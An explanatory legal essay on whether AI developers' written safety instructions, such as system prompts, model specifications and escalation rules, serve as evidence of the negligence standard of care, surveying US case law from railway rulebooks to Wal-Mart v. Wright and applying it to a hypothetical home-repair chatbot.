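# Written AI Safety Instructions as Evidence of the Standard of Care

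## Negligence, product liability and the documents at issue

AI developers and the businesses that use their models write down how the systems should behave and how staff should handle risk. These written safety instructions range from a few lines of hidden text that steer a chatbot to long published plans for testing a model before its release. Few began as legal documents, but when someone suffers harm and sues, either side may present them to a jury. The injured person may use them to show that the company neglected a precaution it had itself thought necessary, and the company may use them to show that it took safety seriously. The dispute is then about the standard of care, which is the conduct the law requires of anyone whose activities could hurt other people.

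In the United States, most of the relevant law is tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. State judges have made most of it case by case, so it varies somewhat by state. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls advance regulation of AI development "anemic" and expects tort law to do most of the governing until that changes. Courts have only recently begun hearing the first large batch of suits. Lawyers disagree about how much weight a company's own safety rules should carry in such cases. Part of the disagreement is about incentives, since a company may write fewer rules if it expects opponents to quote them in court.

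### The elements of negligence

Negligence is the most general claim in tort law. The plaintiff (the person suing) must show that four things are more likely true than not: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached it by acting less carefully than the law requires, the breach caused harm, and the harm is of a kind the law compensates, typically injury to body or property.

Duty is rarely difficult to establish. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people whom their activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. To prove causation, a plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and that the link between the two is not too remote or unforeseeable. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*,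 Choi (2024) expects developers to argue that they could not have foreseen a malicious user's prompts, an argument with mixed prospects. Choi thinks developers are unlikely to succeed in arguing that the model is an independent actor whose behaviour breaks the chain of causation.

Company documents bear mainly on breach. The test for breach is objective, so jurors compare the defendant's conduct with what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same circumstances, whatever the defendant honestly believed. In the classic case, *Vaughan v. Menlove* (England, 1837), neighbours repeatedly warned a farmer that his haystack might catch fire. He disagreed, the hay ignited, and the fire spread to nearby buildings. The court held that following his own best judgment was not enough, because that test would set a different rule for every defendant and make the neighbours' safety depend on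 his opinions.

Choi infers that the law would expect the same of an unpaid hobbyist and a paid expert working on AI. Neither could plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, but neither would have to adopt cutting-edge research that practitioners had not yet taken up. By the same logic, a company's private opinion of what is careful, whether strict or lax, does not set the legal standard, though it may help a jury decide what that standard is.

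Juries need help applying the standard of care because it is vague. In most cases, according to a California decision quoted in Justia's *CACI No. 400. Negligence*, courts have set nothing more precise than the conduct of a reasonably prudent person under like circumstances. Those circumstances include the danger, and under New Mexico's jury instruction, NMOneSource's *13-1603. Ordinary care*, the amount of care required rises with the risk a person should foresee. Jurors have a fair idea of how a careful driver behaves, but most have no idea how a careful AI developer does, so a concrete written rule from the defendant's own files is an obvious guide.

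Courts judge doctors and lawyers differently, by whether they followed an accepted practice of their profession. Choi thinks this customary standard may suit AI developers better while methods are changing fast and experts disagree. If courts agreed, evidence of what other developers do would matter far more than it does under the ordinary rule.

### Custom and The T.J. Hooper

Under the ordinary rule, an industry's usual practice is relevant to the standard of care but does not settle it. American lawyers trace this rule to a 1932 federal appeal about two tugs. The full opinion is online in Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper, 60 F.2d 737 (2d Cir. 1932)*. In March 1928 the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when they met a gale off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. A weather station at Arlington broadcast forecasts twice a day. Four other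 tows had taken shelter at the Delaware Breakwater after the morning report or its equivalent, and the evening report was worse. The masters of the *Hooper* and *Montrose* heard neither report because the radio sets on board did not work. The sets belonged to the masters, and the tugs' owner had neither supplied nor supervised them.

Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable even though only one coastal line equipped its tugs with radios. Common practice is usually prudent practice, he wrote, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and "Courts must in the end say what is required." Hand also gave a narrower reason, which later quotations tend to omit. Some tugs had radios and some did not, so there was no custom, and the court could simply say that those who thought the device necessary were right. Hand technically found the tugs "unseaworthy", a concept from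 shipping law, but courts have cited the opinion ever since as authority on negligence.

Courts now treat following industry custom as evidence of due care and departing from it as evidence of negligence. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) reviewed 107 cases that discussed industry standards and found that following a standard almost never wins a case outright, and departing from one rarely loses a case on its own. The cases came from keyword searches, and the paper does not claim that they are comprehensive. ChatGPT wrote the first draft of the case analysis, which Hurwitz and Lu then revised. Neither point is much cause for concern, because the finding closely matches older doctrine. The paper also urges particular caution about custom in AI, because custom deserves respect for the experience it reflects of what goes wrong, and the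 industry is too young to have much of that experience.

### Statutes and private rules

Breaking a statute has a much stronger effect. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010) summarizes the common law, and courts often follow it. Under its section 14, a person who violates a statute without excuse is negligent if lawmakers designed the statute to prevent the type of accident that occurred and to protect a class of people that includes the victim. Lawyers call this negligence per se, and a strong majority of states accept it. In California, under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se* (2025), jurors who decide that the defendant broke the law, and that the violation was a substantial factor in the harm, "must find" negligence unless they also find an excuse. A violation is excused, for example, if the defendant reasonably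 tried to comply or if complying would have been more dangerous.

No such rule applies to a company's private instructions or a trade body's guidelines. Kritchevsky (2018), in *What Does Law Have to Do With It?*, illustrates the difference with a child who drowns in a hotel's unfenced pool. If a state law required a fence, the judge tells the jury that the law sets the standard, and the jury decides only whether the hotel broke the law and whether that caused the death. If only an industry guideline recommended a fence, the jury may at most weigh the guideline with the other evidence, and the parents must still persuade the jury that the hotel acted unreasonably. A hotel that followed either the statute or the guideline can offer its compliance as evidence of care, but compliance is not a complete defence in either case.

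The usual justification for limiting negligence per se to legal rules is that a legislature has authority to decide how much safety the public should have and a private body does not. Kritchevsky finds that courts have argued this poorly. The first American decision to use the phrase "negligence per se", from Pennsylvania in 1841, involved no statute. A crew had anchored a ship at night in a busy river without the customary lights. Courts later confined the doctrine to legal rules and never clearly explained why. Kritchevsky's remedy, however, is to treat breaking a statute only as evidence of negligence unless the legislature intended more, which gives no support for treating a company's internal rule as law.

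### Product liability

Someone hurt by a product can also sue its seller over a defect in the product. Whether a chatbot counts as a product is in dispute. The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on products, reprinted in the CALI casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, recognises three kinds of defect.

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. In one Texas case, a jury awarded Tiburicio Ledesma $215,380 after he blamed a crash on the rear axle assembly of a nearly new Ford pickup. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial in 2007 because the trial judge had not told jurors that they must find a deviation from Ford's "specifications or planned output". The standard for this claim is therefore the maker's own plan, and this is the one place in the ordinary law of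 accidents where a company's private document can come close to deciding the question by itself.

A design defect is a danger in the product's plan. Under the Restatement, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Some courts ask instead whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether its risks outweighed its usefulness. The Restatement's test for a warning defect is similar to its design test, with better instructions or warnings in place of the better design. Because design and warning claims depend so heavily on what is "reasonable," Choi regards most of modern product liability as close to negligence.

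### The documents

Five kinds of document come up repeatedly. They differ in who writes them, whom they address and what happens when someone departs from them.

| Document | Author | Audience | Force | Usually published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt: text placed before a user's messages to instruct the model | The developer, or the business deploying the model | The model | Steers answers directly, though unreliably | No, with exceptions |
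| Model specification: a statement of how a developer intends its models to behave | The developer | Staff who train and test models, the models themselves, often the public | Shapes training; describes an aim that the model may miss | By some leading developers |
| Usage policy: rules on what customers may do with a system | The developer or deployer | Customers and users | Usually part of a contract; the company can suspend those who break it | Yes |
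| Safety framework: a plan for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results | The developer's leadership and safety staff | Staff, regulators, the public | A company commitment, and in some places a legal requirement | By the largest developers |
| Escalation rules: directions on when staff must review or report a dangerous conversation | The developer's or deployer's safety and legal teams | Employees and contractors | Binds staff through their employment or contract | No |

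A usage policy has to be public because customers cannot agree to terms they have not seen. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a comparable document called a constitution. Anthropic also releases the system prompts of its Claude apps, but a business that builds a chatbot on someone else's model normally treats its prompt as a trade secret. Outsiders tend to see escalation rules only through leaks or discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents.

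Hurwitz and Lu sort the AI standards likely to reach courts by function: management processes, technical tests, operational safeguards, and labelling or marketing. A safety framework is mostly a management process. System prompts and escalation rules are operational safeguards, which Hurwitz and Lu expect to appear most in negligence claims because they resemble everyday precautions. A model specification fits the scheme badly because it is partly an engineering target and partly a public statement of values. Hurwitz and Lu argue that where few outside engineering norms exist, a company's documented internal processes may be the most concrete standard available to a court.

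### An example: the home-repair chatbot

In a hypothetical case, a company runs a chatbot that gives home repair advice. Its system prompt includes an instruction never to give directions for working on wiring while the power is on. Competing chatbots have no such rule. A user asks how to replace a socket without switching off the circuit, the model provides the steps, and the user follows them and suffers a severe shock.

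If no statute covers the matter, the user cannot rely on negligence per se and must persuade a jury that a reasonably careful company would have done more. The company will point out that it did more than any of its rivals. The user can cite *The T.J. Hooper* to argue that the rivals may all be lagging. The tugs in that case also had radios on board, but nobody responsible for them had checked that they worked. A written instruction that the company never tested would look rather similar. The parallel is much weaker if the company did test the instruction and the model followed it in all but a handful of thousands of trials.

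In a product liability claim on the same facts, the user might argue that the answer departed from the chatbot's intended design, that a separate filter to block such answers was a reasonable alternative, or that nothing on the screen warned that electrical advice could be unreliable. Causation would remain an open question under any of these theories. The same steps may appear in many online videos, and the company could argue that this user would have tried the job without the chatbot's answer.

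### What a document can show

The instruction in the prompt could serve the user's case in four ways, and it is not equally good evidence for each.

A written safety instruction is strongest as evidence of what the company knew. A company that writes a rule against giving instructions for live electrical work must have thought that the chatbot might give them and that they could hurt someone. The instruction's date also matters. Hurwitz and Lu describe a Mississippi case, *Fillingane*, in which a technical standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry had widely known in 1974. Companies can revise system prompts at any time, so a lawyer would want the version in force on the day of the accident and the instruction's revision history.

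The instruction is limited evidence of what the company could have done. It shows that adding a sentence to a prompt was feasible, but the company did add it, and the model gave the steps anyway. The user needs evidence that something more effective was available, such as a filter, a test or a human check. Later documents can help show this even when they cannot prove earlier knowledge. In *Sappington v. Skyjack*, a federal appeals court allowed the use of a safety standard adopted after the machine was made, because it was relevant to whether a safer design had been feasible.

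This user never saw the system prompt, so they cannot have relied on it as a promise. If the company had advertised that its chatbot refuses live electrical work, or published the same rule in a model specification, the user could argue that the statement was misleading or that the company had taken on a duty to make it true. Hurwitz and Lu note that courts typically want proof of reliance or increased risk before they turn a voluntary policy into a legal duty. They also report a Maryland case, *Herrera v. Sherrill*, in which the judge allowed expert opinion that a company had promoted its compliance with safety standards without testing for it.

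Finally, the instruction may show what the company considered reasonable care, but its wording supports opposite readings. The drafters may have believed that any responsible repair service would refuse such requests, in which case the company fell below its own idea of reasonable care. Or they may have believed that ordinary care required only a warning, and added the ban as a margin of safety that no competitor offered. The jury would have to learn which they believed from emails, test records or the drafters' testimony.

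## The view that breaking one's own safety rule is evidence of negligence

Most American courts that had ruled on the question by the 1950s would have let jurors see the home-repair company's instruction and decide what it meant. On this view, a company's failure to follow its own written safety rule is evidence of carelessness, but it does not decide the case. Jurors still ask what a reasonably careful company would have done, but they do so knowing what this company thought best before it was sued.

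### Railway rulebooks and the 1956 count

Railways and streetcar companies were the defendants in most of the early cases. Winters (1959), in *The Evidentiary Value of Defendant's Safety Rules in a Negligence Action*, attributes this to their constant contact with the public. The companies also governed their crews by written rules, so an injured person's lawyer could often point to the exact rule that a driver or brakeman had ignored. Winters counts decisions from the House of Lords in 1878, Ohio in 1899 and Massachusetts in 1904 among the leading cases for admitting such rules. Minnesota's highest court ruled against admitting them in 1898, as did Iowa's in 1912.

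A 1956 annotation in *American Law Reports* surveyed cases on whether a company's own safety rules are admissible as evidence of negligence. About three quarters of the jurisdictions that had considered the question admitted them. *Garrison v. DC Transit System, Inc* (1964), a District of Columbia Court of Appeals decision, quotes the usual reason, that a company's rule gives "some indication of the care required under the circumstances" but is not conclusive.

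That fraction is seventy years old, and it leaves out every state whose courts had not yet addressed the question. Judges who cited it in the 1960s took it from the annotation without updating it, although their own decisions changed the count. It is still good evidence that admitting the rules was once the clear majority position, but it is not a reliable measure of the exact split today.

New York's intermediate appeal courts disagreed on this question until the New York Court of Appeals decided *Danbois v. New York Cent. RR Co* (1963). On a stormy November evening in 1957, a freight crew spent at least half an hour moving railway cars back and forth across a country highway. The crossing had no watchman, gates or signals. A station wagon spun in front of Robert Danbois, its headlights blinded him, and he skidded into the side of the train. Under the railroad's rule 103, a crew member "must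 protect the crossing" during such an operation, but nobody had done so.

The trial judge told jurors that breaking rule 103 was not negligence in itself. They first had to decide whether reasonable prudence required what the rule required, and if the rule demanded more, Danbois could not rely on it. The New York Court of Appeals approved this instruction. It likened the rules of a large company serving the public to municipal ordinances, but added that a judge might have to exclude a rule that clearly went beyond reasonable care. The court also considered the merits of rule 103, reasoning that a railroad need not post a flagman every time an ordinary train crosses a road, but that a crew that expects to block the road on and off for a long time may well need to warn drivers.

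In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the Supreme Court of California applied similar reasoning to a less strict kind of document. A police officer answering a bank robbery call drove through what several witnesses said was a red light and hit Arthur Dillenbeck's car. Dillenbeck died two days later. Some witnesses estimated the officer's speed at 40 to 60 miles per hour, while the officer estimated it at 30. The department's training bulletins advised officers driving against a signal to slow to about 15 at a blind intersection. The trial judge excluded the bulletins from evidence, and the jury found for the city, 10 to 2. The state supreme court reversed the judgment because the jury should have seen the bulletins.

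The city had argued that the bulletins were teaching material, not rules. Two dissenting judges agreed, and complained that the majority had taken single sentences out of lectures nearly twenty years old. The majority thought the label did not matter and asked whether the text specifically indicated how the employer had balanced safety against efficiency. A guideline that leaves room for discretion can meet this test, but a general exhortation to be careful cannot, because it adds nothing to what jurors already know.

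The test matters for AI because many of the documents at issue read more like training bulletins than like rule 103. A model specification's broad commitment to avoiding harm would probably fail the test, but a passage explaining which repair questions a model should refuse, and what usefulness the developer gives up as a result, would have a good chance of passing.

### From a broken rule to a careless company

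The argument is that the company knew of the danger, could afford the precaution, believed that due care required it, and did not take it. A written rule supports some of these claims much better than others.

A company's safety rule is most useful as evidence that the company knew of a danger. Winters points out that for this purpose the plaintiff only has to show that the rule existed, not that anyone broke it. In *Bryan v. Southern Pacific* (Arizona, 1955), a railroad's rule required a crew member to go into an unguarded crossing before the crew sent a car rolling across it without an engine. One such car hit a motorist, and the court admitted the rule as evidence that the railroad knew, or should have known, that the practice was dangerous.

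A safety rule is evidence of how burdensome a precaution would be only if it prescribes a particular act, which an order to use extreme caution does not. A company that adopts a specific rule has presumably concluded that staff can follow it and still get their work done. The Supreme Court of California called such rules "an informed judgment as to the feasibility of certain precautions". A company can answer that it tried the rule and found it unworkable.

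Belief about due care is harder to prove. The plaintiff uses the company's earlier statement to contradict its present one. Courts normally exclude out-of-court statements as hearsay when a party offers them to prove that they are true, but they make an exception for an opponent's own statements, and the court in *Dillenbeck* relied on that exception. Watkins (2008) argues the plaintiffs' side in *The admissibility of a defendant's written policies and procedures* and quotes a 1994 opinion by Justice Mosk of the same court. Mosk thought a hospital's policies could be a more reliable guide than expert witnesses, because the hospital writes its policies to direct future treatment, while an expert may be justifying past treatment for a lawsuit. His point has some force in AI cases, where experts have few settled practices to draw on.

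Still, a company may write a rule out of excessive caution, and under *Dillenbeck* it may tell the jury so. The court's example was a police bulletin telling officers to assume that all other motorists are partially deaf. Nobody would infer from the bulletin that the department considered officers negligent whenever they failed to assume this.

The argument can succeed without proof that the drafters believed the law required the precaution. If jurors learn that the danger was serious, that the company knew about it and that the precaution was cheap, they may find the omission unreasonable. The view is most persuasive in this form, because jurors weigh risk and cost in any negligence case and don't have to determine what the drafters believed.

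*Dillenbeck* also permits the inference that an employee who ignored an employer's safety instruction was careless, treating the violation itself as some evidence of this, whatever the instruction says. Winters explains that this is fair because a reasonable employee would think about the rule before acting. The company sees more of the operation than any one worker does, and other people depend on the pattern of conduct the rule creates.

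The rule must also have been meant to prevent the kind of accident that occurred. Winters describes a Massachusetts case in which a freight train exceeded the railroad's own limit of 25 miles per hour and hit a car at a crossing. The court would not presume that the limit was meant to protect motorists, because other trains went faster over the same crossings. In a New York case, a streetcar company required staff to keep the platform door closed. A child went out onto the platform and jumped off, but the court held that the company had made the rule to stop passengers from distracting the driver. By the same reasoning, an instruction that a chatbot company added to avoid embarrassment or copyright claims would be weak evidence in an injury case, even if obeying it would have prevented the injury.

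Critics reply that this approach punishes companies for writing rules. The court in *Dillenbeck* instead reasoned that safety rules prevent accidents and so almost certainly reduce an employer's total liability, and that the employer can always argue that a particular rule was too strict. Winters adds that writing no rules is also risky, because courts have let plaintiffs show that a company carelessly failed to make rules where a complex and dangerous operation needed them.

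Neither the court nor Winters offered data to support their prediction. It is plausible for a railroad, which will face claims over most serious collisions whether or not it has a rulebook. It is less certain for a company that expects few injured users to connect their injuries with its product, because that company saves less by preventing accidents and has more reason to worry about its own documents.

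### Wigmore's warning and the jury instruction

John Henry Wigmore, who wrote a leading American treatise on evidence, gave both the usual reason for admitting company rules and the main limit on their use. In a passage that Winters quotes, Wigmore treated an employer's regulations as "some evidence of his belief" about how much care the law demands, and therefore as evidence that an act breaking them was negligent. But he also warned that treating the defendant's conduct as a sufficient legal standard would mean abandoning the standard set by law, so judges should admit the evidence "with an express caution that it is merely evidential".

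In *Steinberg v. Lomenick* (1988), the Florida District Court of Appeal applied the warning strictly. A boy had fallen in a school playground, and the school's rules told supervisors to keep every child in view at all times. The jury saw the rules and found that the school had not been negligent. The boy's parents appealed because the judge had refused to tell jurors that breaking the rules was evidence of negligence. The appeal court agreed with the judge, reasoning that a broken rule is not evidence of negligence until the jury has decided that the rule matches the standard of care.

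In *Peal ex rel. Peal v. Smith* (1994), the North Carolina Court of Appeals approved a jury instruction that adopting a safety policy is at least some evidence that a reasonably prudent person would follow it. A construction company's handbook barred anyone under the influence of alcohol from the work site, but employees often drank beer in the company's parking lot after work. Supervisors knew about this, and some of them joined in on the day of the accident. One employee, Howard Smith, then drove onto a bridge, crossed the centre line and hit a car, killing Regina Peal's father and leaving her with permanent brain damage. The jury awarded Peal $2.25 million.

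Courts that agree on admitting company rules can still disagree about how far the judge may guide jurors in using them. The Indiana Supreme Court's *Wal-Mart v. Wright* (2002), the best-known authority for the opposing view, also concerned the wording of a jury instruction. Defence lawyers writing for Bloomberg Law advise companies to try first to have the policy excluded and, if that fails, to ask for a jury instruction that could not be read as making the policy a minimum standard of care.

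Section 13 of the Third Restatement treats custom with the same caution, as evidence that is not conclusive. Its main text concerns what other people in like circumstances do, so it applies at most by analogy to a rule that only one company has adopted. The analogy is incomplete because complying with custom "confirms that the actor has behaved in an ordinary way", according to a comment quoted in Open Casebook's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*, whereas a private rule stricter than everyone else's does not show what is ordinary. Such a rule can still show that the company foresaw a danger and had a practical way to reduce it.

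In *Dillenbeck*, the court suggested that breaking an employer's rule is more persuasive evidence than departing from custom, because the employee has also disobeyed a direct order. It treated the police bulletins as a shorthand for the custom of driving emergency vehicles in Los Angeles. That was reasonable for a police force, whose own practice makes up much of the local custom, but it would not be for one chatbot company whose rivals have no such rule.

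### Duties that a company takes on

Under the doctrine of voluntary undertaking, a company can also acquire a duty by starting to protect someone: it must then use reasonable care, even if it had no duty to start. For example, if a railroad posts a watchman at a crossing and drivers come to rely on him, the railroad may be liable if it carelessly leaves the post empty. The plaintiff typically has to show such reliance or that the careless performance increased the danger.

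Plaintiffs sometimes argue that a written policy is an undertaking of this kind. *Peal* gives them only partial support. The North Carolina Court of Appeals quoted an earlier decision's statement that written policies help show what duty a defendant has voluntarily assumed, but it agreed with the construction company that adopting the alcohol policy "standing alone" did not make it liable. The court found a duty by combining the policy with an existing rule that employers must take reasonable care to control employees on their premises, even outside working hours, when they have the ability and the need to do so. Two supervisors testified that the policy was meant to protect the public as well as the workforce. This helped Peal considerably because it answered any objection that the policy was only about safety on the site.

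The litigation over Syngenta's genetically modified corn set a clearer limit. Syngenta sold seed with a trait called MIR 162 before China had approved it for import. The trait spread through the American corn supply, China rejected shipments, and farmers who had never bought the seed sued over the fall in prices. They argued that Syngenta had undertaken to comply with an industry policy on introducing new genetically modified products. In *In re Syngenta AG MIR 162 Corn Litigation* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas rejected this theory without deciding whether Syngenta had made such an undertaking. Kansas imposes liability based on an undertaking only for physical harm, and the farmers' losses were financial. The farmers pointed out that courts elsewhere had allowed economic claims, but the court was bound by Kansas law.

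The farmers still had a case after losing this argument. In *In re Syngenta AG MIR 162 Corn Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, 2015), the same judge had already recognised an ordinary duty of reasonable care in the timing, manner and scope of the seed's launch, largely because the farmers alleged that Syngenta had foreseen exactly the harm that followed. A plaintiff who can establish an ordinary duty may have little need to prove an undertaking.

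The 2017 ruling also barred the farmers from using alleged misrepresentations in an ordinary negligence claim. They would have had to meet the separate, stricter requirements for a claim based on false statements. Someone who sues an AI developer over a promise in a published model specification could face the same obstacle.

### The home-repair chatbot under this view

In a state that follows the majority rule, the user who suffered the shock should be able to introduce the system prompt as evidence. The instruction is written, has a safety purpose, and forbids the directions that led to the injury. A judge following *Danbois* would tell jurors to ask whether a reasonably careful company would have kept its chatbot from giving those directions, and to disregard the instruction if it required more than reasonable care.

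In the railway cases, a crew member ignored the rule, and the law holds an employer liable for an employee's carelessness at work. It is harder to say who broke the rule in the chatbot case, where the company wrote the instruction and the model failed to follow it. A model is not an employee whom a jury can find careless, so the inference that *Dillenbeck* drew from disobedience is harder to apply. The user must show that the people who built and ran the service were careless. Engineers may never have tested the instruction, or they may have seen the model give the dangerous steps once in every fifty trials and launched it anyway. With that test result in evidence, the company would look much like the supervisors in *Peal*, who knew that employees were ignoring the alcohol policy and let them continue.

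The word "never" in the prompt is also weaker evidence of the company's beliefs than it would be in a railway rulebook. A railway writes its rulebook to tell people what it expects of them, but an engineer may write "never" in a prompt because the model follows a flat ban more reliably than a qualified one. The company could fairly say that it chose the word for that effect, without considering whether an occasional failure would amount to negligence.

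An undertaking would be harder to establish. The user's injury is physical, so the limit in the Syngenta case would not matter. But the user never relied on the hidden instruction, and a ban that sometimes fails leaves the user no worse off than having no ban at all. An advertised ban would give the user a stronger claim. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, the parents have also used the company's written rules for its models to support their case.

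Rules addressed to staff fit the older cases much better. Suppose the company required an employee to review within minutes any conversation its software flagged for live electrical work, and the employee on duty ignored the alert while the user was still asking questions. The user could make almost the same argument as Danbois, because the company had told a particular person to guard against a particular danger and that person had not done it.

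## The view that a company's own rules should not set the legal standard

Many judges who accept a company's safety rule as evidence still worry about how jurors will use it. A juror who learns that a company broke its own rule may stop there without asking whether reasonable care required the rule. Courts have responded in ways that range from correcting the jury instructions to excluding the rule from evidence.

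### The puddle at Wal-Mart

The Indiana Supreme Court's *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright* (2002) is the best-known decision supporting this view, and one of the milder ones. Ruth Ann Wright slipped in a puddle in the outdoor garden area of a Wal-Mart in Carmel, Indiana. Both sides agreed to put before the jury a "Store Manual" assembled from Wal-Mart's employee documents. Under the manual, staff were never to leave a spill unattended and had to cordon off the area until the floor was safe. Witnesses disagreed about whether these rules applied outdoors. The garden area's manager thought the manual covered only the inside of the store, while a former general manager thought staff should use it as a guide to cleaning up any hazard.

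On appeal, Wal-Mart challenged only the second paragraph of a jury instruction that Wright's side had drafted. The first paragraph let jurors consider any violation of the manual along with the other evidence. The second told them that a violation helped show what care Wal-Mart itself "recognized" as ordinary care (another name for reasonable care). Wal-Mart had objected that a company can set itself standards above ordinary care, but the judge gave the instruction anyway. The jury assessed Wright's damages at $600,000 and put 30% of the fault on her, which left her with $420,000.

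The Indiana Supreme Court reversed and ordered a new trial. It thought the paragraph misdescribed even Wal-Mart's beliefs. A shop may want spills cleaned up quickly to look tidy or protect its merchandise, so a strict rule does not show that the company thought the law required as much. The court also held that Wal-Mart's beliefs would be irrelevant even if the manual revealed them, because the legal standard is objective. Justice Boehm wrote, "This door swings both ways." The farmer in *Vaughan v. Menlove* could not excuse himself by sincerely believing that his haystack was safe, and by the same logic Wal-Mart could not be held liable for believing that it should do better than the law required.

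An appeal court can let a verdict stand despite a mistaken jury instruction if the mistake made no difference, but the manual had been too prominent in Wright's trial for that. During jury selection, Wright's counsel asked a potential juror how she would feel if she had not followed her employer's handbook, and she agreed that she would have fallen below what the company thought reasonable. In closing, counsel read parts of the manual aloud and told jurors that it showed "what is reasonable under the circumstances."

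The jury could still consider the manual itself. Wal-Mart had agreed to its admission, and the court accepted that older Indiana cases supported admitting it. *Wright* therefore limits what a judge may tell jurors about a company's rules but does not support excluding those rules from evidence. A plaintiff in Indiana can still show jurors such a manual, prove that staff ignored it, and use that to argue negligence.

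The court's reasoning leaves a gap, though. Wigmore would admit company rules because they are evidence of what the company believed, but the court called that belief irrelevant. The manual must then be relevant to something else, such as whether Wal-Mart knew that puddles injure customers and whether it could easily have put out a cone. The court did not say this explicitly, but neither of its objections rules out those uses.

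### When the policy is the whole case

Courts in Texas and Florida have gone further and ruled against plaintiffs who had little evidence of the standard of care beyond the company's own policy.

In March 1998, Larry Fulgham was hauling a refrigerated trailer through Kentucky when its coupling tore loose and the trailer and tractor overturned. The trailer belonged to FFE, a freight company that inspected its trailers every 60 days, although federal regulations required only a yearly inspection. Fulgham's safety expert knew of no industry standard and thought 60 days was reasonable because FFE had chosen that interval. The trial judge excluded this opinion and ended the case without sending it to the jury.

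In *FFE Transportation Services, Inc. v. Larry Fulgham and Debra Fulgham* (2004), the Texas Supreme Court justices agreed that the Fulghams had no usable evidence of what a reasonably prudent operator would do. They held only that FFE's policy, "taken alone, does not establish the standard of care", not that company policies are no evidence at all, and an FFE witness had described the 60-day schedule at trial. They also sent the case back to a lower court, partly to consider whether the judge should have excluded the expert's opinion. The decision is still strict in practice. The court required expert testimony because most people know nothing about trailer couplings, and an expert who can only point to the defendant's own policy does not meet that requirement.

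In Florida's leading recent case, *Discount Tire Co. vs Tammy Bradford* (2023), the Fifth District Court of Appeal held that a company's internal policies are relevant to the standard of care but cannot create or define the duty by themselves. Michael Bradford bought two new tyres from Discount Tire in 2017, and the shop put them on the rear wheels of his truck and moved the old rear tyres to the front. Four months later the tread of a fourteen-year-old front tyre came apart on a motorway, and Bradford and his son died in the crash. The company's policy was not to service tyres more than ten years old. The family's expert on the tyre trade conceded that this went "above and beyond" what other retailers did, and the only other shop he could name with the policy was his own. The court reversed an order for a new trial and restored judgment for the company.

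The court's treatment of the other evidence is less convincing. The same expert had testified that some tyre and vehicle manufacturers warned against using tyres older than six or ten years. The court set this aside because those were the standards of two other industries, and nobody had proved a standard for tyre shops. Yet under *The T.J. Hooper*, a whole trade can fall short of reasonable care. The manufacturers' warnings, together with an engineer's testimony that the tyre failed because it was too old, might have supported a finding of negligence without the policy. But the deciding question in the appeal was whether the policy was enough to save the case, and a long line of Florida decisions supported the court's answer.

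### New York's exclusion of stricter rules

New York courts admit some company rules as evidence and exclude others, depending on how much care the rules require. In *Sherman v. Robinson* (1992), a case about a convenience store that sold alcohol to a teenager, the New York Court of Appeals addressed the store's company manual in a footnote. It wrote that breaking a company's rules "cannot be considered evidence of negligence" when those rules require more than reasonable care.

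The same court, the New York Court of Appeals, applied the footnote to an opera house in *Gilson v Metropolitan Opera* (2005). Staff guidelines called for ushers with flashlights to escort ticket holders to their seats when the lights were low. A man with Parkinson's disease came back late from the interval without an escort and fell onto Estelle Gilson, who tumbled down four steps. The court held that the guidelines went beyond ordinary care and could not be a basis for liability.

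The New York Appellate Division, a lower court, stated the rule most strongly in *Branham v Loews Orpheum Cinemas, Inc* (2006). Lottie Branham had tripped over a boy sitting in the dark aisle of a cinema. To win, she had to prove that the cinema knew or should have known about the boy. The cinema's policy was to send an employee down the aisles every 15 to 20 minutes, and the trial judge thought this raised a question for a jury. The appeal judges disagreed by four to one, holding that rules that demand more than reasonable care "must be excluded, as a matter of law." The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, affirmed in *Branham v Loews Orpheum Cinemas, Inc* (2007), a short ruling that Branham had not shown the cinema had notice of the boy. It did not discuss the aisle checks, so it neither adopted nor rejected the stronger wording.

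New York judges have applied the exclusion widely. In *Lesser v. Manhattan and Bronx Surface Transit Operating Authority*, a 1990 case about snow on the steps of a bus, an appeals court ruled that jurors should not have seen instructions to "make every effort" to clear the steps and to "take every precaution" for passengers. According to the New York Appellate Digest's *Internal Rule That Bus Driver Must Assist Passengers Off the Bus Exceeded* (2017), a later court held that a bus company's rule about helping passengers off the bus also required more than ordinary care.

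### Virginia and the older Michigan law

Virginia excludes a company's private rules whether they are strict or lax. In *Virginia Railway & Power Co. v. Godsey* (1915), a passenger had fallen from the step of a crowded streetcar in Richmond. The Supreme Court of Virginia held that the jury should not have seen the company's rules, because only the law can set a person's duty to others. It added that the passenger had never heard of the rules, so they could not have influenced what she did. The exclusion also applies to the defence, so a company cannot prove that it took care by showing that it followed its own rules.

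Virginia's judges have kept this position knowing that it is unusual. In *Pullen v. Nickens* (1983), the state's Supreme Court acknowledged that most states admit such rules as evidence, but it ordered a new trial for a highway worker because jurors had seen his department's guidelines on warning signs and cones. The court distinguished an earlier case in which an employee had sued a railway. The railway's employees had to know and obey its safety rules, which were part of their contractual relationship with it, whereas nobody in *Pullen* had known of the guidelines or relied on them.

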